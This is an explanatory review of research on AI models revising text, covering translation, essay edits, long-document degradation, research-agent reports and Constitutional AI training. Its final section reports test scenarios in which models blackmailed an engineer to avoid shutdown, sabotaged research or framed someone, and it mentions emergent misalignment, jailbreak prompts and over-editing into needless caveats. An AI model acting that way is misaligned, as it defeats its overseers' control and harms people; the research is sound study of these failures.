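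Simply asking for a better translation generally worked at least as well as giving more elaborate instructions. For DeepSeek-V3, it raised the overall score by 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 for listing errors before revising and 2.3 for asking the model to concentrate on accuracy. Asking it to concentrate on accuracy produced the largest gain in accuracy itself (1.0 point), so that instruction may suit texts where accuracy matters more than polish. When the model revised without seeing the source, accuracy fell by 3.8 points, even though the prompt told it to keep the meaning.

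Professional translators then marked errors in more than a million words of output from four models. The table shows how the plain request changed the models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

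Tan and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to fluency, but style and terminology improved more than fluency did for three of the four models. Accuracy fell slightly for the same three. Revision did better in a smaller comparison, in which translators judged short passages by DeepSeek-V3 before and after revision. Excluding ties, they preferred the revised version 97.5% of the time for fluency and 76.1% for accuracy. The accuracy result came almost entirely from Spanish, where they preferred the revised version in 37 of 40 cases. In German, they preferred it in 14 of 27, about what chance would give.

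The models didn't seem to be looking for errors, which should have led them to change the words they had been least sure of when translating. A model's uncertainty about a word predicted whether it would change that word no better than chance. Revising also made DeepSeek-V3's translations more probable, by its own estimate, as text in the target language, but less probable as translations of the source. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model revises a text towards the way it would naturally write.

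The choice of reviser is important. One round of revision by DeepSeek-V3 raised the score of a translation by the much weaker Qwen2.5-14B from 64.8 to 83.1. When Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translation, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9.

### How professional writers rate edited AI prose

AI prose can be fluent and still have faults that professional writers complain about, such as clichés and needless explanation. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited. The trained models list the weak phrases in a draft, write a replacement for each, and insert the replacements.

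The researchers generated 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and 20 edited versions of each. A small scoring model, also trained on the experts' edits, picked the best edit of each draft. Nine professional writers, who did not see the scores, then ranked three versions of each text. The best-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, a randomly chosen edit 2.09 and the unedited draft 2.26.

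A single edit therefore helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from choosing among 20 edits. Even the small gain may be overstated, because the researchers had already discarded edits that scored below the draft. They also didn't test whether choosing the best of 20 new drafts would have worked as well.

Choosing the best revision depends on having a good judge. On 4,729 pairs of texts that people had already compared, the scoring model agreed with the human preference 74.3% of the time. GPT-4o agreed only 40.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and it did especially badly when one text was by a person and the other by a model. An ordinary chatbot used to pick the best revision may therefore favor the one that sounds most like a chatbot wrote it.

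Editing may not be the best way to produce good prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred human writing to text from prompted models in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers trained models on particular authors' books, the experts preferred the AI text. None of these texts were edited drafts, so the study doesn't show whether such training would also make models better at editing.

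### Changes nobody asked for

People often ask a model only to fix their grammar and get back a text with a different argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions ranging from general improvement to grammar corrections only.

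One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for these cars. In a grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion, but left the student's conclusion unchanged.

Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns often means less personal experience in the essay. The experts' comments don't explain these shifts, although some asked for changes of content that could have conflicted with an instruction to edit lightly. The shifts were larger when the researchers left the comments out.

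Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, measured the loss of a writer's individual habits in another way. They took 450 English essays by learners from nine native-language groups and asked GPT-4o to identify each writer's native language, first from the original and then from edited versions. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The table includes part of a sentence by a Hindi speaker.

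| Version | Wording | Language identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "searches the way how to learn english" | 88.9% |
| Minimal correction by a person | "searches for the way to learn English" | 85.1% |
| Grammar correction by GPT-4o mini | "searches for ways to learn English" | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | 28.7% |

Correcting the real errors hardly affected identification, so most of the clues lay in unusual but acceptable phrasing. A program built to make minimal corrections left almost as many clues (84.2%) as the human editor did. A chatbot simply asked to correct grammar removed far more. A specialised tool is therefore the better choice for light correction if the writer wants to keep their own phrasing. Some writers may be glad to lose these clues, for example if they fear prejudice. But the paraphrase also left out the point that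 the learners wanted to learn English, despite an instruction to preserve the meaning.

### What readers infer about the writer

Changes like these affect what readers think of the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. One of three models then produced a version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or only a rating of agreement. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their views. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

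Writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more optimistic (9.6), more extreme in their politics (4.5) and less angry when they used AI. Readers were also more likely to take them for educated, well-paid native speakers. These averages include paragraphs that a model wrote almost from nothing. Revision distorts less than writing from scratch, but the effect is still substantial. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from, 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to "improve" and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite".

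The finding about extreme opinions seems to conflict with another result from Abdulhai and colleagues. In their separate trial, people who relied heavily on a model to write about whether money brings happiness were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than people who wrote without one. The heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The tasks also differed, because the British writers had always given the model a position to defend, which it may have strengthened. Someone who only asks for an essay on a question may get an even-handed one.

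Letting writers check the AI text did little to protect them from appearing more extreme. They edited it in only 23% of cases, mostly lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63%. Many objected in principle to appearing more extreme, but warning them that this could happen didn't change how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

The AI text also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and there was no significant difference where it had changed them least.

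Röttger and colleagues tried two ways to stop models exaggerating writers' opinions in text written from bullet points. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Generating several versions and selecting the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by about half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the selected versions to their own text only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%, probably because these versions also made them seem less confident and less clear. A company that trains its writing assistant on what users prefer would therefore have little reason to remove the exaggeration.

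## Long documents and repeated rounds of revision

People who work on a long document with a model usually ask for several rounds of changes. Each round starts from the last round's output, so if a figure is changed by mistake and nobody notices, the next round starts with the wrong figure. A reviser that sees only the latest version can't compare it with earlier ones.

Suppose each round keeps a share r of the content intact and no later round repairs the damage. Then

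content intact after n rounds = rⁿ

If r is 0.98, ten rounds leave about 82% of the content intact and twenty leave about 67%. A 2% loss is one line in fifty, which is easy to miss in a single new version. The formula assumes the same proportional loss in every round, but the loss varies in real revisions.

### Five paraphrases of a medical sentence

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this build-up in how certain a sentence sounds. In one example, a radiology report mentions chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gives the disease as the cause.

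The researchers had models paraphrase sentences from such reports, then paraphrase the paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each sentence had an independent 20% chance of becoming more certain in each round, the share would have reached 67% after five. The slower rise is plausible because only half of the sentences were chosen for containing a hedge, and a sentence that is already certain can't become much more certain. For scientific findings, most of the shift came in the first round.

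Another model judged which version sounded more certain. People agreed only weakly with each other on this, but the model's judgments matched their average more closely than a typical person's did. Changing the prompt reduced the shifts but did not eliminate them.

### DELEGATE-52

The program that scored edited recipes against their originals is part of DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from April 2026 that tests how damage builds up in 52 kinds of working document, including Python code and fiction. It pairs each edit with its inverse. For example, one instruction might tell the model to reorder the sections of a report and record the old order in a separate file, and the next would tell it to restore that order. A model that makes both edits correctly returns the original document, so nobody has to write a reference answer. The scoring program measures how much of the original content the final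 document contains.

The standard test has ten such pairs, or 20 edits, on documents of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Every edit takes place in a new session, and the model also receives irrelevant files, as it might in real work. The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows some of the models' scores out of 100, along with how often a document lost at least ten points in one pair of edits.

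| Model | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more | Share of all damage from such drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 60.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 79.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

GPT 5.4's score is equivalent to an average loss of about 1.7% per edit, but few documents degraded that steadily. Most pairs of edits did little or no harm, and then a single pair would lower the score by 10 to 30 points or more. The stronger models mainly had fewer of these failures and had them later.

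The damage also slowed down. A constant loss of 1.7% per edit would leave about 19% of the content after 100 edits, but GPT 5.4 still scored 58.7. This may be because the longer test repeated the same edits, and the earlier rounds had already damaged the content those edits were likely to damage. However, the researchers did see new errors in the repeats.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot because the document still looks complete. Python was the exception to the general decline, with strong models losing less than 1% of it on average.

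Scores fell as documents got longer. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files made almost no difference after the first two edits, but after 20 it raised the model's standard score from 71.5 to 77.8. Models also had more trouble with edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than with local edits.

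The researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for running code and handling files, and all four did worse, even though a program can move a paragraph without retyping it. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

### How far the benchmark applies

DELEGATE-52 can use only edits that have an exact inverse. "Make this recipe more appealing" has none, so the scores don't cover most of the style revision that people ask for. The benchmark also scores each edit and its inverse together. A model that carries out only part of the first instruction has less to undo, so it may score better. When GPT 5.4 checked a sample of 12,409 edits, it found that models had only partly carried out 16.7% of them, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

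The tools were also simple. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the benchmark as a stress test rather than a measure of overall ability. According to the note, commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems.

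Better software around the model probably doesn't remove the problem. *DocOps* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools) on 210 jobs in ordinary file formats, using several combinations of models and agent software. Performance fell substantially when a job required the agent to keep track of more steps or preserve more of a file's structure.

The DELEGATE-52 scores are for models from early 2026 and before. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, so the newest models probably do better than the ones in the table. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested slightly later models on computer code and found that they still changed more than they needed to. GPT-5.5, on its high reasoning setting, fixed 82.3% of the bugs at the first attempt. But its unnecessary changes, those beyond the smallest known fix, were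 more than four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7's.

### Research agents that revise their reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to revise their reports after a simulated user commented on them. The questions the reports answered came with lists of what a good report should cover. A content comment asked for one missing item from the list, a format comment asked for a change such as adding bullet points or a summary, and a third message only asked the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

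The *break rate* here is the share of items fully or partly covered in the first report that the revised report covered less well. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent | Content comments carried out | Break rate, content comment | Break rate, format comment | Break rate, "reflect and revise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
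| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

The agents did what the user asked more than 90% of the time but still usually produced a less complete report. For example, a hypothetical report might fully cover 12 of 20 equally important items, each worth one point. Adding the requested item gains one point, but if the revision weakens 31% of the 12 items already covered, the report loses between 1.9 and 3.7 points, depending on whether the weakened items keep partial credit. In the experiment, content comments lowered the coverage score for every agent except DR Tulu, by 2 to 11.5 points out of 100.

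Some of this may be noise, because the model that graded the reports could mark the same passage differently the second time. But the lowest break rate in the table is 8.5%, so noise probably explains less than a third of the 31% average for content comments.

Citations also got worse. After a content comment, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent. After the request to reflect, it fell by 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's agent, and 68% of that agent's reports then had no citations.

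By the fourth version, the agents were still breaking roughly 20% to 30% of what they had covered, including things they had added at the user's request. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests in its second version, but its fourth version satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far, even though the earlier comments were still in the conversation.

Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies on 75 of the questions. In one, a model turned the comment into a step-by-step edit plan. In the other, a separate reviser, Qwen3-30B-A3B with web search, made the changes. For OpenAI's agent, the plan reduced the break rate after a content comment from 29.6% to 16.1%, and the separate reviser reduced it to 10.7%. With the reviser, coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. But support for cited claims fell more with the reviser (30.4 points) than without it (22.2), possibly because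 the reviser hadn't done the original research.

### Feedback on the research

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, gave broader comments than requests for missing items. They told an agent where its research had fallen short, for example that it should look at a company's quarterly filings rather than annual summaries. They used LangChain's agent with three models. The agent received the question, its last report and the feedback, then planned, searched and wrote the whole report again.

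The table shows scores out of 100 on 50 tasks. The last two columns show, for the second guided round, the share of satisfied requirements the agent lost and the share of cited web pages it kept.

| Model | First report | "Reflect and revise" | First guided round | Second guided round | Requirements lost | Citations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 18.6% | 37.2% |
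| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 9.0% | 54.0% |

Asking the agent to reflect barely improved its report, even though it ran more searches. After reflecting, GPT-4.1 met 15.6% of the requirements it had missed but lost 14.7% of those it had met. One round of guidance added 8 to 15 points. The model that wrote the guidance had seen which requirements the report failed, although it was told not to restate them, so a human reviewer without the marking scheme might help less.

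These results look much better than those of Chen and colleagues, who tested almost the same agent with GPT-4.1 mini. Their agent broke 38.6% of covered items after a content comment, while here GPT-4.1 mini lost 14.5% of satisfied requirements in its first guided round. The tasks differed, and Chen and colleagues also counted an item as broken if it fell from full to partial coverage. The breadth of the comments may also matter, since in Chen and colleagues' tests, agents that received several requests at once broke less and improved more than agents that received one.

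The second guided round added little for GPT-4.1 mini and made GPT-4.1's reports worse. GPT-4.1 kept only 1.8% of the five-word sequences in its previous report, so it was practically starting over and had to satisfy every requirement again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 26.7%, lost far fewer requirements, and fixed missed ones at a slightly higher rate than the GPT models. Models that kept more text lost fewer requirements, but three models are too few to establish that one caused the other.

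A rewrite can go wrong even with good advice. In a task about the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1 after the rewrite. The agent found some of the quarterly figures it had been told to look for, but said another was unavailable and left out the calculations that needed it. It also changed a correct profit figure to a wrong one and dropped a $500 million bond from its list of debts.

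### Making changes in place

The simplest way to protect a passage from unintended changes is to have the model write only the edits. The model can identify the span to change and supply a replacement, and an ordinary program can make the substitution, leaving everything outside the span exactly as it was.

In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) built a small editor along these lines. At each step it inserts, deletes or replaces a span, or does nothing. They trained it on automatic scores for readability, fluency and grammar, which a model can often raise by cutting difficult sentences. With a penalty for changing the meaning, the editor preserved 93% of the content by an automatic measure, compared with 62% without the penalty. Small edits can therefore remove much of a text if the reviser has the wrong goal.

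Changing one span can also make another part of the document wrong. If someone rewrites a figure's caption, a paragraph ten pages later may still describe the old one. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a map of which parts of a document refer to or depend on each other. For each edit, the system gives the model the target section and the parts connected to it. It then checks whether references still point to something that exists and whether terms are still consistent.

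Across six models, LEDGER raised the consistency score from 57% to 76%. The main alternative also changed only the target section but gave the model the whole document, so the improvement came from how LEDGER chooses the context and checks the result. The scoring slightly favours LEDGER because it rewards some of the things LEDGER checks.

The case for editing spans is therefore strong in principle but has little direct evidence. None of these experiments had one model make the same changes both in place and by rewriting the document. The tools in DELEGATE-52 allowed editing in place and didn't help, but GPT 5.4 wrote files out itself in about half of its tool-based edits. Editing in place may work better if the software applies the changes and doesn't let the model regenerate the file.

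### Comparing versions and rejecting bad rounds

After each round, someone should compare the new version with the previous one, starting with changes outside the requested span. The DELEGATE-52 results suggest that this would catch much of the damage, because most of it came in a few large failures, but none of the studies measured how much a person would notice. Checking the length isn't enough for strong models, which tend to corrupt content rather than delete it, and general similarity scores also miss much of this corruption. For accounts or a bibliography, a program that compares every entry is safer.

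The 11-round test on heated arguments also supports keeping the original text and comparing revisions against it, but no experiment here tested whether giving the reviser the original in every round reduces the drift. If the user has asked for substantive changes, the comparison needs a list of them, or it will flag every approved change as an error.

A system should keep a new version only if it does better on some check, as FACTCORRECTOR does with factual precision. CyberCorrect's small gain from being able to return to an earlier answer gives this rule some direct support. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026), which improves the software around voice agents, uses a stricter rule and keeps the current version unless a change passes both a "development gate" and a "protection gate". A similar rule for documents would require a revision to fix what the user complained about and leave the rest no worse.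 The research agents would often have met the first requirement but not the second.

The check has to detect the kind of damage that revision causes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a model rephrase hospital notes five times, each time from its previous output. The researchers then trained programs on the results. Programs that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital did about as well as before, but those that assigned diagnosis codes got steadily worse because the notes had lost fine clinical detail. Checking only the predictions about returning patients would have missed this loss.

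### When to stop

Stopping early has the best support of these precautions. The evidence includes the weak second round of guidance for the GPT models and the results of *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which followed up to five passes of revision on a question-answering dataset. The models revised their own answers, or worked from separate answers by the same model or an answer by another model. Almost all of any gain came in the first pass. The paper recommends using the extra computation for new, independent answers or outside checks.

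More rounds can still help when the text is poor. The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in the second guided round had averaged 44.7 before it, while those that got worse had averaged 66.2. Chance alone would produce part of this gap, since extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But a weak report also has more to fix and less that revision could damage, just as a low starting accuracy favours revision in the break-even formula.

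No fixed number of rounds suits every document, and none of these studies tested a rule for choosing one. A reasonable default is to collect all the comments, use them to guide one revision, and start another round only if a specific fault remains. If a user keeps thinking of new requests, it is better to send them together than one at a time.

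## Training a model on its own revised answers

The methods described so far use extra computation every time they revise a text. A developer can instead have a model revise many answers once and then fine-tune a model on the revised answers, which means continuing its training on them. If this works, the model's first answers resemble the revised ones, and nobody has to ask for a revision.

The best-known case is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They replaced those labels with a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain language.

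### From a harmful answer to a training example

The method starts with a model that human ratings have trained to be helpful but not harmless, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. The largest version had 52 billion parameters. The supervised stage works as follows:

1. The model answers a harmful request. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the researchers made this advice up).
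2. The researchers' program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each consists of an instruction to criticise and an instruction to revise. Told to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, the model writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It now advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
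4. The program puts the new answer in the place of the old one and repeats steps 2 and 3 with another random draw, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the requests and the revised answers. The original answers and the criticisms are left out.

The prompts also needed worked examples, because the model sometimes wrote a criticism when it should have written a revision.

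People trying to provoke bad behaviour wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model generated another 140,335. Revising the answer to each request four times gives about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the trained model helpful, Bai and colleagues also included two ordinary answers for each of 135,296 other requests. They fine-tuned a pretrained model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. The paper's introduction describes training only on the final revisions, but its methods section includes the revisions from all four rounds.

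### What each round added

The researchers scored the revisions with models trained to predict human preferences. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell, while a score combining the two rose. The researchers warn that these scores are less reliable at high values. After reading the answers themselves, they judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed little.

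In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. In its first revision, the model advises against theft and suggests food banks. In its second criticism, it calls this answer perfect but then rewrites it slightly anyway. In its fourth criticism, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing suggests that a child is asking. The fourth revision therefore no longer mentions that theft is illegal and adds general advice about behaving ethically. This looks like over-editing caused by a principle that didn't fit the request.

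Using more principles didn't noticeably change the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues still preferred a longer list because it made the revisions more varied, which helps the reinforcement learning that follows.

The researchers also tried asking for a revision without a criticism first. This made smaller models' revisions worse but made almost no difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. The instruction to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers kept the criticism step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, although an inaccurate criticism doesn't reliably explain why a text changed.

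When crowdworkers compared the models in conversation, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful model, but also less helpful. It was more harmful than a model trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Where the preference labels come from

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues use the revisions only as texts for the model to imitate in supervised training. They don't train the model on pairs in which the revision is preferred to the original, although people often assume they do.

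The preference labels come from the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to each harmful request, neither a revision of the other, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons, one per request, with human comparisons for helpfulness and used them for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting models much less harmful than the model trained only on revisions.

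Hugging Face's widely used tutorial *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) builds preference pairs from original and revised answers, and mistakenly credits the idea to Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper.

### What the training transfers

Each training example contains only a request and a good answer. The model learns to give in one step the kind of answer that previously took a draft, a criticism and a rewrite. It gets no practice in criticising or revising, so this training shouldn't be expected to make it better at correcting itself.

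*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains the model to write a draft, reflect on it and then write a final answer. During training the model sees constitutions drawn at random from a large pool, so that users can later supply their own principles. The reward requires the final answer to improve on the draft, and the draft to be no worse than the original model's answers, so the model gains no reward by drafting badly on purpose. The disadvantage is that the model has to write all three parts every time, whereas a model trained on finished revisions writes only the final answer.

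Training data can also come from revisions made during ordinary use. *Reflect* (2026) describes a system that revises its answers to fit a constitution as it produces them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 of the revised answers.

Kamoi and colleagues object that nobody asked the model for a harmless answer until the revision step. Their objection suggests that it would be simpler to ask for a good answer at the start and train on that. Anthropic later tried this too.

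### The revision has to be better

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a condition for the method to succeed: the revision must score higher than the original. If this had to hold for every answer, it would be too strict, because fine-tuning learns from thousands of examples at once. A more realistic requirement is

average score of revisions > average score of originals

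Even this isn't enough, because the score may measure only harmlessness, and a model can learn a fault that appears in many of the revisions even if they are otherwise good.

Small models don't always make their answers less harmful by revising them. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) disabled the tendency to refuse in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had them criticise and revise their answers to 90 harmful requests, without any training on the results. The two models based on Llama became much less harmful after revision. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some criticisms suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 usually noticed the harm, but sometimes added a warning and kept the dangerous content. The comparison is not quite fair, because disabling refusals had damaged Gemma and Qwen more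 than the Llama-based models. Qwen's score on a test of everyday morality fell by 20 points.

*Contextual Constitutional AI* describes a case in which the criticism and revision were both productive, but the revised answer was still harmful and would have gone into the training data. To prevent this, the paper proposes choosing principles that suit the request instead of drawing them at random.

As an experiment, Hugging Face changed two principles so that revisions would turn down bad requests with sarcasm. In one example from the data, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store. The resulting answer insults the user's intelligence but still recommends night because fewer people are around.

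### Correcting bad answers or deleting them

To keep a model from learning the faults in its training answers, a developer could delete the bad ones or rewrite them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two methods. The experiment used *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chats, after deleting some of the bad answers or having another model correct them. For unrelated questions, the table shows the percentage of the trained model's coherent answers that a judge found misaligned.

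| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Each condition had only three training runs, so the difference at 10% could be due to chance. The larger differences are more reliable, and correction also beat deletion in tests with a second model and with bad financial advice. At the 25% level, answers to new medical questions scored 12.9 points higher out of 100 with correction than with deletion.

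Correcting bad answers works better than deleting them partly because it leaves a smaller share of bad answers in the training data. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowers their share from 50% to about 43%, while correcting that quarter lowers it to 37.5%. When Epifano deleted a quarter and added the same number of good answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, so good answers to any medical question provided roughly half of the benefit.

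Paraphrasing 10% of the bad answers without changing their advice didn't help, leaving the rate at 29.6%. The bad answers came from a published dataset rather than the model itself, but the result still supports checking what a rewrite changed before training on it.

### Two open reproductions

A team at Hugging Face had Mistral 7B Instruct answer prompts, then criticise and revise its answers using Anthropic's principles. They needed their own worked examples, partly to stop revisions from opening with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response". They then fine-tuned the base Mistral 7B model on the revisions mixed with a large set of helpful conversations.

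Adding revisions didn't make the model less helpful. A small share of them raised its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team attributes this to the Mistral model that wrote the revisions, which was already a good assistant and from which the new model learned some of its skill. If so, the gain came from copying a better model rather than from self-improvement.

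The model trained on revisions avoided harmful content on all ten test requests, compared with five for a model trained without revisions. When the requests came with a well-known prompt for getting around safety training, the scores fell to five and one. Ten requests are far too few for a precise estimate. Further training on preference pairs didn't change either score.

Xue Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, got a much worse result with Llama 3 8B. Zhang trained the model on 10,000 of its own revised answers, then had it write pairs of new answers. GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer in each pair, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these choices to train the model further.

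| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Most of the loss in helpfulness came in the second turn of the conversation. The model had also begun to end some answers with an endless series of polite goodbyes and smileys. Xue Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences.

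The paper concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. One experiment with one model size can't establish that, and Hugging Face reported no such collapse with a model of similar size. Hugging Face, like Anthropic, mixed in many helpful answers, while Xue Zhang describes training only on revised answers to harmful questions. This difference could explain some of the lost helpfulness. The model was tested only after both stages, so the results don't show how much damage the revisions did by themselves.

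In a later student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Xue Zhang had GPT-4o-mini clean the data before each stage. It removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings, but had to preserve the meaning and keep all refusals. Training then ran smoothly. Cleaning is an inexpensive precaution, but the project didn't test the finished model's helpfulness, safety or tendency to repeat itself, so it is unclear whether cleaning prevents the collapse.

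### Anthropic's rewritten advice

Anthropic still uses revision in training. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company's model, Claude, criticises and revises its answers during training according to a new, detailed constitution.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the rewriting step matters. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma.

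Claude wrote the user's messages and improved them, then answered each one while part of the constitution was in its prompt. A new session of Claude then read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. The table shows how often the trained model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

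| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Advice, all steps | about 1% |
| Advice, user's messages not improved | 2% |
| Advice, answers not rewritten | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, the advice had almost no effect. The model had already seen part of the constitution when it wrote the first answers, so the improvement can't come simply from showing it a new standard. The tests also differ quite a lot from the training conversations. In the tests, the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it, so it couldn't do well just by repeating learned answers.

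The experiment doesn't show what made the rewritten answers better. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare rewriting with writing several answers and keeping the best. They think that explaining the reasons for a choice teaches more than the choice alone. They expect that newer models could combine the answering and rewriting steps.

In an earlier attempt, the researchers trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the tests, keeping only transcripts in which it behaved well. This lowered misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they added instructions about ethics and honesty to the prompt used to generate the answers, then removed them before training, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account on the company's website, credits the 3% result to "rewriting the responses". According to the fuller account, the model wrote new answers under better instructions,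 which is the simpler method suggested by Kamoi and colleagues' objection. It worked well, but used about ten times as much training text as the advice data.

Anthropic also had Claude write articles and stories about AI that follows the constitution. A new session reviewed each draft and could copy it unchanged if it was already good. A further step filtered the results. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic didn't report how much of that reduction came from the rewriting.

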